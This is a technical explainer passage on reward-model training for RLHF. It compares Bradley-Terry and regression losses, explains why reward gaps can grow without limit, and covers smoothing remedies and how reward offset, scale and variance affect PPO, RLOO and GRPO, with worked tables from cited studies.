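A reward model can rank test pairs well and still work poorly for reinforcement learning, so the policies trained with it are a better test. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with PPO twice, once using their best Bradley-Terry model and once using an older regression model. They also ran DPO, which needs no reward model, on the annotators' comparisons and on comparisons derived from the ratings.

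GPT-4 models judged the results on three benchmarks. Arena Hard and AlpacaEval 2 measure how often the policy's answer beats a reference answer, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length. MT Bench scores answers from 1 to 10.

| Policy | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT Bench | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 | 1,729 |
| PPO, Bradley-Terry model | 58.6 | 43.8 | 8.74 | 1,843 |
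| PPO, older regression model | 49.3 | 38.2 | 8.71 | 1,506 |
| DPO, annotators' comparisons | 52.8 | 40.4 | 8.66 | 1,502 |
| DPO, comparisons from ratings | 47.7 | 32.6 | 8.61 | 1,609 |

The Bradley-Terry model produced the better policy, which led by 9.3 points on Arena Hard, well beyond the margin of error. PPO with the regression model made the policy worse on that benchmark. However, the two reward models differ in much more than their loss. The regression model was built on Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1 and was trained only on ratings. The Bradley-Terry model was trained on ratings and comparisons, and scored 94.1 on RewardBench, compared with 88.8 for the regression model. Its policy was also trained for two rounds, while the other policy was trained for one because a second didn't help.

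PPO with the helpfulness-only regression model would have been a much closer match, because that model has the same base model as the Bradley-Terry one and scored 93.0. Wang and colleagues don't report a run with it.

The DPO runs are better controlled, because they use the same base model, source dataset and loss. The policy trained on the annotators' own comparisons scored 5.1 points higher on Arena Hard and 7.8 points higher on AlpacaEval than the one trained on comparisons derived from ratings, though both scored lower on Arena Hard than the model they started from. The gap between them supports the earlier finding that direct comparisons add information, but it doesn't show which loss makes a better reward model.

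### A matched test in translation

An earlier comparison in machine translation went as far as training the policy, though Wang and colleagues call their later study the first head-to-head comparison on adequately matched data. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected judgements of 800 English translations of German sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated the translations from 1 to 5, and 14 compared them in 400 pairs.

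The students agreed with one another about equally in both tasks, scoring 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the ratings rose to 0.28 after they were adjusted for each student's leniency. There is no equivalent adjustment for comparisons.

The researchers then trained one small network on the ratings by squared error and another on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. To prevent overfitting, they added 90,000 automatically scored translations of other material to the training data. They used each network as the reward model to train a translation system with REINFORCE, and measured the result in BLEU, which counts how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference.

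The system started at 27.0 BLEU. It reached 28.1 with the regression model and 27.8 with the Bradley-Terry model, averaged over three runs. When the researchers replaced the students' judgements with automatic scores based on reference translations, it reached 28.2 with regression and 27.8 with Bradley-Terry. So noise in human judgements can't be the only reason regression did better.

The undetermined prompt offset is another possible reason. Kreutzer and colleagues used a running average of all rewards as the baseline, rather than a separate average for each sentence. If the Bradley-Terry model scored every translation of one sentence too high, that error stayed in the updates. RLOO and GRPO would have removed it, because they compare each response with other responses to the same prompt.

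Their test of the reward models probably had the same problem. It correlated the scores of 1,314 translations, presumably of many different sentences, with the number of edits each one needed. The correlation was −0.22 for regression and −0.13 for Bradley-Terry (more negative is better). A model that ranks the translations of each sentence perfectly could still do badly on this test if its offsets varied between sentences. Regression did better when scores had to be comparable across prompts, but its advantage might shrink or disappear with a separate baseline for each prompt.

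### Labels without human error

An older experiment removes both human error and most of the offset problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games from comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. The clips usually began in different situations, so the comparisons linked scores across situations, unlike comparisons of responses to a single prompt.

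In one test, a program with access to the true reward supplied the labels. For each pair of clips, it either picked the clip with the higher total reward or gave the exact total for each clip. When it gave totals, the researchers trained the reward model to predict them by minimizing squared error. Each robotics task used 700 labels and five runs, and each Atari game used 5,500 labels and three runs. The researchers judged the agents by the true reward they earned.

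Comparisons worked much better than exact totals on the robotics tasks, even though the totals contain all the information in the comparisons and more. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of the rewards varied so much. Under squared error, an error of 10% on a clip worth 100 adds 100 to the loss, while predicting 0 for a clip worth 1 adds only 1. Training therefore favors accuracy on the clips with large rewards, even if the agent needs to learn from the others. The Bradley-Terry loss limits how much any single pair can influence training.

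On the Atari games, the researchers clipped the rewards so that in effect only their sign mattered. The two methods often gave quite different results, but neither consistently did better. Ratings of language model responses are more like the Atari case, since a scale from 0 to 4 limits how large an error can be. The robotics result is more relevant when the ratings have no fixed range, for example when they come from another reward model.

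### Judges who rate and judges who compare

Even with good labels, which kind of reward model does better can depend on how people judge the finished policies. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares two reward models, one trained on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on its rankings. Each model picked the best of 64 responses to a prompt. The rankings model's choices beat responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, 45.1% of the time, and the ratings model's choices did so 39.2% of the time.

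The results from human judges were less clear, because they depended on whether the judges ranked or rated the responses. When they ranked the responses, the rankings model improved the win rate by 11.2 points over the supervised fine-tuned model, and the ratings model by 5.3. When they rated each response, the rankings model's improvement fell to 4.3 points, slightly below the ratings model's 5. GPT-3.5-Turbo was similarly inconsistent as a judge.

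RewardBench, Arena Hard and AlpacaEval all test which of two responses is better, so they may favour reward models trained on comparisons. If they do, the tie at 70 billion parameters slightly understates how well regression did. The same bias would make the PPO result with the older regression model even harder to interpret.

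## Why the Bradley-Terry loss may have no finite minimum

Suppose we train a Bradley-Terry reward model on only one annotator's single comparison of two responses. Its loss is 0.127 at a reward gap of 2, 0.018 at a gap of 4 and 0.002 at a gap of 6. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so no finite gap minimises it. The margin and scaled losses described earlier have the same property.

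Gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, shows how fast the gap grows. If training adjusts the gap g directly, it grows at a rate equal to the pull on the pair:

$$\frac{dg}{dt}=1-\sigma(g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{g}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad g+e^{g}=t+1$$

Here t is the amount of training, and the gap starts at zero.

| Training t | Reward gap | Predicted preference | Loss |
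|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 89.8% | 0.107 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 99.0% | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 99.99% | 0.0001 |

The gap soon grows like ln t, so each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 to it. The growth never stops, but it is slow enough that it can look like convergence on a training curve.

By contrast, regression on ratings of 4 and 3 makes the gap between the scores converge to 1. If both scores start at zero, the gap under gradient flow is $1-e^{-2t}$, which is within 0.0001 of 1 from t = 5 onward.

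### The condition for finite scores

Contradictory comparisons can keep the gaps finite. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957) with the exact condition for finite gaps. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose no item in the lower group has ever beaten one in the upper group. Raising all the upper scores by the same amount leaves the gaps within each group unchanged but raises every upper item relative to every lower one. If any comparisons link the groups, the loss keeps falling as the upper scores rise. If none do, the loss stays the same, so the distance between the groups is undetermined.

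The condition is also sufficient. If the scores of n items span a range D, some two neighbours in the sorted order must be at least D/(n−1) apart. By the condition, some item below this gap has beaten one above it, and the loss on that comparison alone is at least D/(n−1). The total loss therefore grows without limit as the scores spread out, so its minimum is at a finite spread.

*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the condition as a graph with an arrow from each winner to each loser. The scores are finite if you can get from any item to any other by following the arrows. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. Comparisons link all three responses, but A has never lost, so its score has no upper limit. If a second annotator prefers C to A, the arrows form a loop through all three. The best fit then puts A 0.42 above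 B, and B 0.42 above C.

A typical preference dataset has two responses per prompt, compared once, so it never meets the condition because the rejected response has never beaten the preferred one. A single complete ranking of several responses doesn't meet it either, because the top response has never lost. If every response had its own free score, training on such a dataset would widen the gap between compared responses without limit, and only parameters shared across prompts can keep the scores finite.

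### Parameters shared across prompts

Consider a reward model that trains only its last layer, so that $r(x,y)=\eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$ with fixed features φ. The reward gap on a pair is

$$g=\eta^{\top}d,\qquad d=\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is then a logistic regression on the difference vectors d. Butler and Whelan use this connection in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* to apply results by Albert and Anderson, who showed in 1984 that logistic regression has no finite solution if the data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights ranks every comparison correctly. The same is true if the weights score some pairs equally, as long as they rank at least one pair correctly and none wrongly.

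Suppose the more detailed answer wins in three of four pairs, each from a different prompt. If detail is the only feature, its weight converges to ln 3, just as it would if four annotators had split three to one on a single pair. Now suppose the model also has a humour feature, and only the less detailed answer that won the fourth pair contains a joke. The model can then rank all four pairs correctly by giving detail a positive weight and humour a larger one. Scaling up both weights always lowers the loss further, so they grow without limit.

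More features make it easier to fit every pair. If no difference vector is a linear combination of the others, a linear layer can produce any set of reward gaps across the pairs, so it can fit any labels. The last layer of Llama 3.1 70B receives 8,192 numbers, more than the 6,766 training pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference. In principle, a new last layer on the frozen network could therefore fit every pair even if the labels were random. Training the whole network gives it still more freedom to do so.

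Soudry and colleagues (2018) showed that when gradient descent trains a linear model on separable data, the length of the weight vector after t steps grows like ln t, but its direction converges to the maximum-margin direction. For weights of a given length, this direction makes the smallest gap among the training pairs as large as possible.

The direction of the weights can take a very long time to settle. Suppose one training pair's winner is one unit more detailed, and another pair's winner cites two more sources. Under gradient flow from zero, the weights are as follows.

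| Training t | Weight on detail | Weight on sources | Sources ÷ detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.81 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 4.15 | 0.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 7.60 | 0.55 |

The ratio starts near 2 and ends at 0.5. Suppose a new prompt has two responses, one that is one unit more detailed and another that cites 1.5 more sources on average. The model scores the one with more sources higher at t = 10 and the more detailed one higher at t = 1,000, even though it ranks both training pairs correctly throughout.

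Part of this argument holds for large networks too. If a network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling the weights in its last linear layer doubles every gap and lowers the loss, so the loss has no finite minimum. The result about direction assumes fixed features and plain gradient descent. Real training changes the features, uses other optimisers and stops after a limited number of steps, so that result is only suggestive for large networks. Every real run ends with finite scores, so their growth matters only if it does harm before training stops.

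### Higher loss with the same accuracy

Suppose a reward model ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly, and every gap has the same size g, whether the ranking is right or wrong. The average loss on those pairs is

$$0.75\log(1+e^{-g})+0.25\log(1+e^{g})$$

The validation loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the reward gap is ln 3. It rises to 1.02 at a gap of 4 and 1.75 at a gap of 7, while accuracy stays at 75%. A rising validation loss therefore shows that the model is overconfident, but doesn't prove that its ranking has got worse. The larger rewards can also affect the policy's training.

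In the first pass over the data, every comparison is new, so each update follows, on average, the gradient of the loss on new comparisons. That loss has a finite minimum wherever annotators can disagree. Later passes reuse the same choices, and repeatedly fitting the reward gap between two responses to one annotator's choice makes the gap grow without limit.

### The explanation behind Iterative Data Smoothing

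In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) attribute overfitting to responses that annotators have rarely compared. In their main example, response A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have rewards of 0. Annotators compare A with B 1,000 times and A with C only once. A has a 73% chance of beating C, but whichever wins, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite. If C wins, it gets the highest score, and a policy trained on these scores would learn to give C instead of A, the better response.

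Stopping training early avoids this mistake. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one gradient step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. If A beats B 731 times out of 1,000 and loses its only comparison with C, the net wins are 461 for A, 1 for C and −462 for B, so A still has the highest score.

This result explains less about ordinary preference data, where each response usually appears in one comparison. After one step, every preferred response would have a net score of 1 and every rejected response a net score of −1. Any benefit of stopping early must then come from the shared features. Features that distinguish winners from losers in many pairs gain weight faster than features that matter in only one pair. Counting net wins also favors responses that are compared often. A response that wins 55 of 100 comparisons has a net score of 10,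 while one that wins all five of its comparisons has a net score of 5.

Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, also called Iterative Data Smoothing, allows longer training by changing the labels. A label y starts at 1 for the preferred response. After each pass, it moves towards the model's own prediction:

$$y\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,y+\beta\,\sigma(g)$$

In this section, β is the speed at which the labels change, not the KL coefficient. With β = 0.7, the value in their neural network experiments, a pair with a gap of 0.5 after the first pass gets a new label of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.62, about 0.74. In the next pass, the loss on that pair is lowest at a gap of 1.02 instead of at infinity.

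The effect is weaker on pairs that annotators have compared often. Suppose a response wins a share p of n comparisons with the same opponent, and training adjusts the gap directly at a learning rate α per comparison. In the limit of small steps, the average label falls by β/(αn) for each unit the gap rises. Both stop changing when the label equals the prediction, which gives

$$p-\sigma(g)=\frac{\beta}{\alpha n}\,g$$

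If β/α is 5, the reward gap on a pair compared once stops at 0.10, so a single comparison has little effect. On a pair compared 1,000 times, with the better response winning 73.1% of them, the gap stops at 0.98, close to the true gap of 1.

Once every label equals the model's prediction, neither the labels nor the scores change again, whatever the scores are. The algorithm as written therefore doesn't support the paper's theorem that, with unlimited data, it can stop only when all responses have equal scores. The proof uses one shared label for the wins and losses on a pair, while the algorithm updates the label of each comparison separately.

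### Tests of Iterative Data Smoothing

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data with reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They took the scores from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores and used the Bradley-Terry model to generate new labels from them. The test loss began to rise after one or two passes through the data with ordinary training, but kept falling with Iterative Data Smoothing.

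They then trained policies with PPO, using the version of each reward model that had the lowest validation loss. The policies trained with ordinary reward models over-optimised within a few thousand steps, while those trained with smoothed ones kept gaining true reward. On Reddit summaries, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell much less with further training, but the policy trained with it still earned clearly less true reward.

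These experiments favoured the method in some ways. The simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the policy had only 125 million parameters. The KL coefficient was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual value in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, so the policy was much freer to exploit errors in the reward model. The smoothed labels could also damage the reward model, so the researchers restored its best checkpoint after each pass.

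### How many passes reward models can take

HelpSteer2-Preference reports the same problem with human labels and a much larger model. Training for more than one pass over the comparisons drastically raised validation loss and lowered RewardBench scores. The lower scores mean the ranking itself got worse, so larger gaps can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues trained their regression models for two passes, but they took that number from earlier work and don't report a comparison with one pass, so this isn't a controlled test of how the two losses respond to longer training.

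*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models were trained on the same data twice, and attributes this to memorisation. Cohere made one pass over about 4 million lower-quality samples, then trained in a second stage with smaller batches and a lower learning rate. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that one pass worked better than longer schedules for a 72-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. *RLBFF* (2025) uses one pass because of earlier reports of overfitting, so it isn't independent evidence.

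In the largest set of experiments, however, many of the best models had made more than one pass over the training data. For *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 Bradley-Terry models with one, two or three passes and several learning rates. Of the best models they list for 18 combinations of base model and training data, eight had made two passes. Several of the reward models that worked well with PPO had also made more than one pass.

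Malik and colleagues used datasets of 80,000 and 270,000 comparisons, many times more than HelpSteer2-Preference has. GPT-4o labelled the larger one, perhaps more consistently than people would. But the amount of data can't be the only explanation, because the Command A reward model collapsed after training on far more. Its peak learning rate in the first stage was 0.00004, twice the highest that Malik and colleagues tried, so it may have memorised more in a single pass. It also matters that they chose their best models using RewardBench 2. This benchmark mostly measures whether the correct response has the highest score, so extra training that only widens the gaps between a model's scores doesn't lower its result.

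Developers therefore have good reason to start with one pass over the training data, though a second pass may not always do harm. They can check both the loss and the accuracy on held-out prompts, since the loss may rise before the accuracy falls.

Memorisation may also affect some pairs much more than others. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied two preference datasets, one with about 58,000 pairs and one with 137,000. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model separately on 25 random subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and left out of five, so they could measure how much training on a pair raised the probability the model gave to its label.

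In both datasets, pairs with a large difference in user ratings gained the most from being in the training data. When the models hadn't trained on such pairs, they did little better on them than on others. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models lower their loss by widening reward gaps on easy pairs, when it would be better to memorise difficult ones. For the smaller dataset, the training loss used the size of the rating difference, which could produce the pattern directly. The loss for the larger dataset didn't, so that result is stronger evidence for their explanation.

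### Remedies for a single pair

Label smoothing treats each label as slightly uncertain. With smoothing of 0.1, the preferred response gets a label of 0.9 and the rejected one 0.1:

$$L=-0.9\log\sigma(g)-0.1\log\sigma(-g)$$

The loss is lowest where σ(g) = 0.9, at a gap of g = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Widening the gap further raises the loss.

A weight penalty adds a cost for large weights. If the gap is the only weight and the penalty is 0.005g², the gap stops where the pull of the label equals the pull of the penalty:

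$$1-\sigma(g)=0.01\,g$$

The solution is about 3.36. Early stopping limits the gap without changing the loss. In the first table, stopping at t = 10 leaves a gap of 2.18.

More evidence affects these methods differently. This table also gives the gap for ten pairs from different prompts that share the same weight and have the same label, with the loss summed over the pairs.

| Method | Gap with one pair | Gap with ten pairs |
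|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Penalty of 0.005g² | 3.36 | 5.2 |
| Stopping at t = 10 | 2.18 | 4.57 |

The penalty and early stopping allow a larger gap when more pairs support it, which is useful if a feature that appears in many pairs is more likely to reflect real quality. Label smoothing sets the same target however many pairs agree, so a model flexible enough to fit every training pair would give them all a gap of 2.20, whether the difference was obvious or annotators found the pair close. Smoothing also assumes the same error rate for every pair, which makes little sense if a program has checked which of two mathematics answers is correct.

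None of these methods detects mistaken labels. If the annotator chose the wrong response, smoothing still leaves the model confidently scoring it higher, but by 2.20 instead of by an ever larger amount. *Command A* uses soft labels that can differ between pairs, and its developers relabeled the first-stage data with an ensemble of reward models. These labels can represent more doubt about close pairs, but they also pass on any errors that the ensemble shares.

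Collecting more votes on the same pair gives evidence of how uncertain the preference is. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) proves that finite scores exist if comparisons link all the items and each item has won at least once against every opponent it has faced. For a single pair, this requires that each response get at least one vote. If 75% of annotators prefer one response, five votes are unanimous 24% of the time and ten votes 6% of the time. If 95% prefer it, even ten votes are unanimous 60% of the time, so repeated labels alone won't keep every score gap finite.

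Repeated labels also help only if the loss uses the disagreement between them. Wang and colleagues combined the votes on each pair into one preference and removed uncertain pairs. This raised the measured agreement between annotators from 0.489 to 0.878, where 1 is perfect, but it also removed the opposing votes that could have kept the gaps finite.

### Overfitting in regression

A regression model can memorise its training data too. If a careless rater gives an excellent answer a 0, a flexible enough network will learn to score that answer 0 and may mark down similar answers, especially over many passes. But the targets are finite, so the gradient from a response's loss is zero once its score matches its rating, and further training doesn't push the scores of different responses further apart.

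Regression can produce large weights even when its targets are finite. For example, if two responses have ratings of 4 and 3 but differ in only one feature, by 0.01, fitting both ratings exactly requires a weight of 100 on that feature. Increasing the feature by one unit in a new response would then raise its score by 100 points. Weight penalties and early stopping can therefore help regression as well, even though its loss has a finite minimum.

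## How offset, scale and variance of the reward disturb policy optimisation

A reward model can rank responses correctly even if its scores for a prompt are all too high, too far apart or too close together. Benchmarks such as RewardBench check only the order, so they don't detect these errors. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so two reward models with the same accuracy can produce very different policies.

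### The policy that the objective aims for

The KL penalty makes it possible to write down the best policy exactly. For one prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Multiply the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

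Solving this for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^\star/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Putting that into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star\big)$$

Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin et al., 2023) gives the same formula as the starting point of DPO, which uses it to express the reward in terms of the policy.

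Adding a prompt offset c(x) to every score multiplies both the numerator and Z by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the offset cancels. The odds between two responses depend only on the reward gap:

$$\frac{\pi^\star(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^\star(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

The offsets that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined therefore make no difference to the ideal policy. They can still make it harder to reach.

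### Prompt offsets add noise to the updates

Prompt offsets also cancel in the exact gradient. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the gradient of the log-probability is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

so adding c(x) to every score adds c(x) times zero. But training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses. If the offset is −15 and nothing corrects for it, the update pushes down whichever response the policy happened to write.

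Suppose a batch contains two prompts with two responses each. The scores are −15 and −14 on prompt A, and 0 and 1 on prompt B. One common correction normalises over the whole batch, subtracting the mean of −7 and dividing by the standard deviation of 7.5. A leave-one-out baseline instead subtracts the score of the other response to the same prompt.

| Response | Score | Normalised over the batch | Leave-one-out |
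|---|---|---|---|
| A, worse | −15 | −1.06 | −1 |
| A, better | −14 | −0.93 | +1 |
| B, worse | 0 | +0.93 | −1 |
| B, better | 1 | +1.06 | +1 |

Normalising over the batch shrinks each gap of 1 to 0.13. It also pushes down both responses to prompt A, including the better one, and pushes up both responses to prompt B. These shared pushes cancel over many samples, but each is about 15 times as large as the part that separates the two responses. If the policy wrote each response to prompt A half the time and training sampled one at a time, the useful part of the average update would match the noise from the shared part after about 225 samples. The leave-one-out baseline avoids this noise because the offset is in both scores and drops out of their difference.

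Large offsets are plausible for Bradley-Terry models. The best model that Wang and colleagues trained had scores spanning about 36 points on RewardBench, though part of that range reflects real differences in quality. With ratings from 0 to 4, regression scores usually have offsets of no more than a few points.

### The reward scale changes the strength of the KL penalty

The optimal policy depends on r and β only through their ratio r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Doubling the reward scale squares that factor, to about 485 million.

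Suppose the starting policy writes the better of two responses once in 1,000 times. One reward model scores it 0.5 higher than the other response. A second reward model ranks every pair the same way, and so has the same accuracy, but scores it 1 higher. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes the better response 13% of the time under the first reward model and 96% of the time under the second. The developer would have to raise β to 0.2 to get the first policy from the second reward model. A KL coefficient that works with one reward model may therefore be far too weak or too strong for another.

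For a Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting gap for a preference probability p multiplies the odds by

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

| Annotators who prefer the first response | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 75% | 3 | 9 | 59,049 |
| 95% | 19 | 361 | 6 trillion |
| 99% | 99 | 9,801 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2023) points out that the KL penalty weakens as preferences approach certainty. If every annotator prefers the first response, the fitted reward gap is infinite, and the optimal policy gives the second response zero probability, whatever the KL coefficient β. In a real reward model the gaps stay finite, but every increase during training weakens the penalty a little more.

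The table also shows which differences in quality influence the policy most. At β = 0.1, the misspelled name from the earlier example, with 95% agreement, changes the odds by a factor of 6 trillion, while the more original essay, with 60% agreement, changes them by a factor of 58. A policy trained for a few passes won't get close to the larger figure, but the objective still favours correct spelling much more strongly than originality.

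### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Scores can also be too close together. Suppose the policy writes response 1 with probability p and response 2 otherwise, and let $z=\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ be the log-odds. Ignoring the KL penalty, the average score changes with z at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dz}\Big(p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_2\Big)=p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)$$

When the two responses are equally likely, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the gradient is a quarter of the gap. A gap of 4 gives a gradient of 1, and a gap of 0.04 gives a gradient of 0.01, even though the reward model ranks the responses correctly in both cases. The gradient is also small when one response is rare. If the policy writes response 1 once in 1,000 times, the gradient is about a thousandth of the gap.

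Reward variance captures both effects. It is the variance of the scores among the responses that the current policy gives to one prompt, in this case $p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)^2$. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low reward variance makes training slow however accurate the reward model is. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time t that exact gradient updates with infinitely small steps need to raise the average reward by a chosen amount satisfies

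$$t\ \ge\ C\,V^{-1/3}$$

The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. The constant C depends on the size of the increase, the KL coefficient, the maximum length of a response and how strongly the network's outputs depend on its parameters. If V is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The proof builds on an earlier result that low reward variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives of the objective are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly. This rules out a slow start followed by rapid progress, which the earlier result alone would allow.

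They then compare two extreme reward models. The first ranks every pair of responses correctly but gives almost the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write, so training with it can take arbitrarily long to reach a given true reward. The second ranks nearly every pair wrongly but gives one good response a much higher score than any other, so training reaches the same true reward in a time at most proportional to one over the starting probability of that response. The proof covers only policies with a separate adjustable parameter for each response, which are much simpler than a language model.

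The best reward model can also depend on the policy. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes generates the first response, but almost never the second, learns quickly from the first reward model and very slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes generates the second response but almost never the first. This dependence doesn't arise in best-of-N sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

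To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained five Bradley-Terry reward models on preferences derived from those scores. For some prompts, the training pairs were responses sampled from the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The other pairs came from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate model with low variance by changing the spacing of ArmoRM's scores but not their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring variance.

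| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with policy samples | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

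Each reward was used to train a policy with RLOO for six passes over the prompts, and every run was repeated three times. The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, even training on the true reward itself was slower than training on one of the learned reward models. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

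These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers designed to have low variance. Comparing the five trained models can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses. Stronger evidence comes from comparing them with the two perfectly accurate rewards, which differ from the trained models in the way the theory requires.

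A fast start also doesn't guarantee a better final policy. With longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on the more accurate reward models usually reached the same true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

A second experiment used four published reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increase in the reward assigned by the model itself. It was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward.

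Neither the regression loss nor the Bradley-Terry loss guarantees enough reward variance. The five trained models all used the Bradley-Terry loss, yet the highest variance was twice the lowest, depending on where the training pairs came from. If annotators are evenly split between the responses a policy writes, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives those responses equal scores. If annotators would rate nearly all of the responses 4, a regression model will also give them nearly equal scores. A developer can check the variance before training the policy by sampling several responses to each prompt and measuring the spread of their scores.

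### Dividing by the spread within a group

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score to remove the prompt offset, then divides by the group's standard deviation to remove the reward scale. With two responses, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether their scores differ by 10 or 0.01.

This corrects for small gaps but not for rare responses. If the policy writes the better kind of response once in 1,000 times, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain one. Updates from the other groups carry no information about that kind of response. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions hold for GRPO as well as for RLOO.

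Normalising also makes a gap of 0.01 as influential as a gap of 10, even if the smaller one is noise in the reward model. The KL penalty is usually not normalised, so its relative strength changes too. Dividing the reward by s has the same effect on the objective as multiplying β by s. On a prompt where the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is a tenth as strong as with the raw scores. The policy is therefore freest to drift on prompts where the responses' scores differ least.

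Dividing by a running standard deviation of all rewards has a different drawback. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* that this standard deviation kept rising during PPO training, so the rewards gradually shrank and the policy learned more slowly. They got better results without this scaling.

### Whether the loss or the optimiser is at fault

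When a policy fails to improve, the cause may be the training algorithm. Wang and colleagues used PPO to train a policy with their best Bradley-Terry reward model, and it scored 58.6 on Arena Hard. A policy trained with the same reward model using REINFORCE, with a leave-one-out baseline and four responses per prompt, scored 85.0.

| Policy | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT Bench | Average length (characters) |
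|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 | 1,729 |
| PPO | 58.6 | 43.8 | 8.74 | 1,843 |
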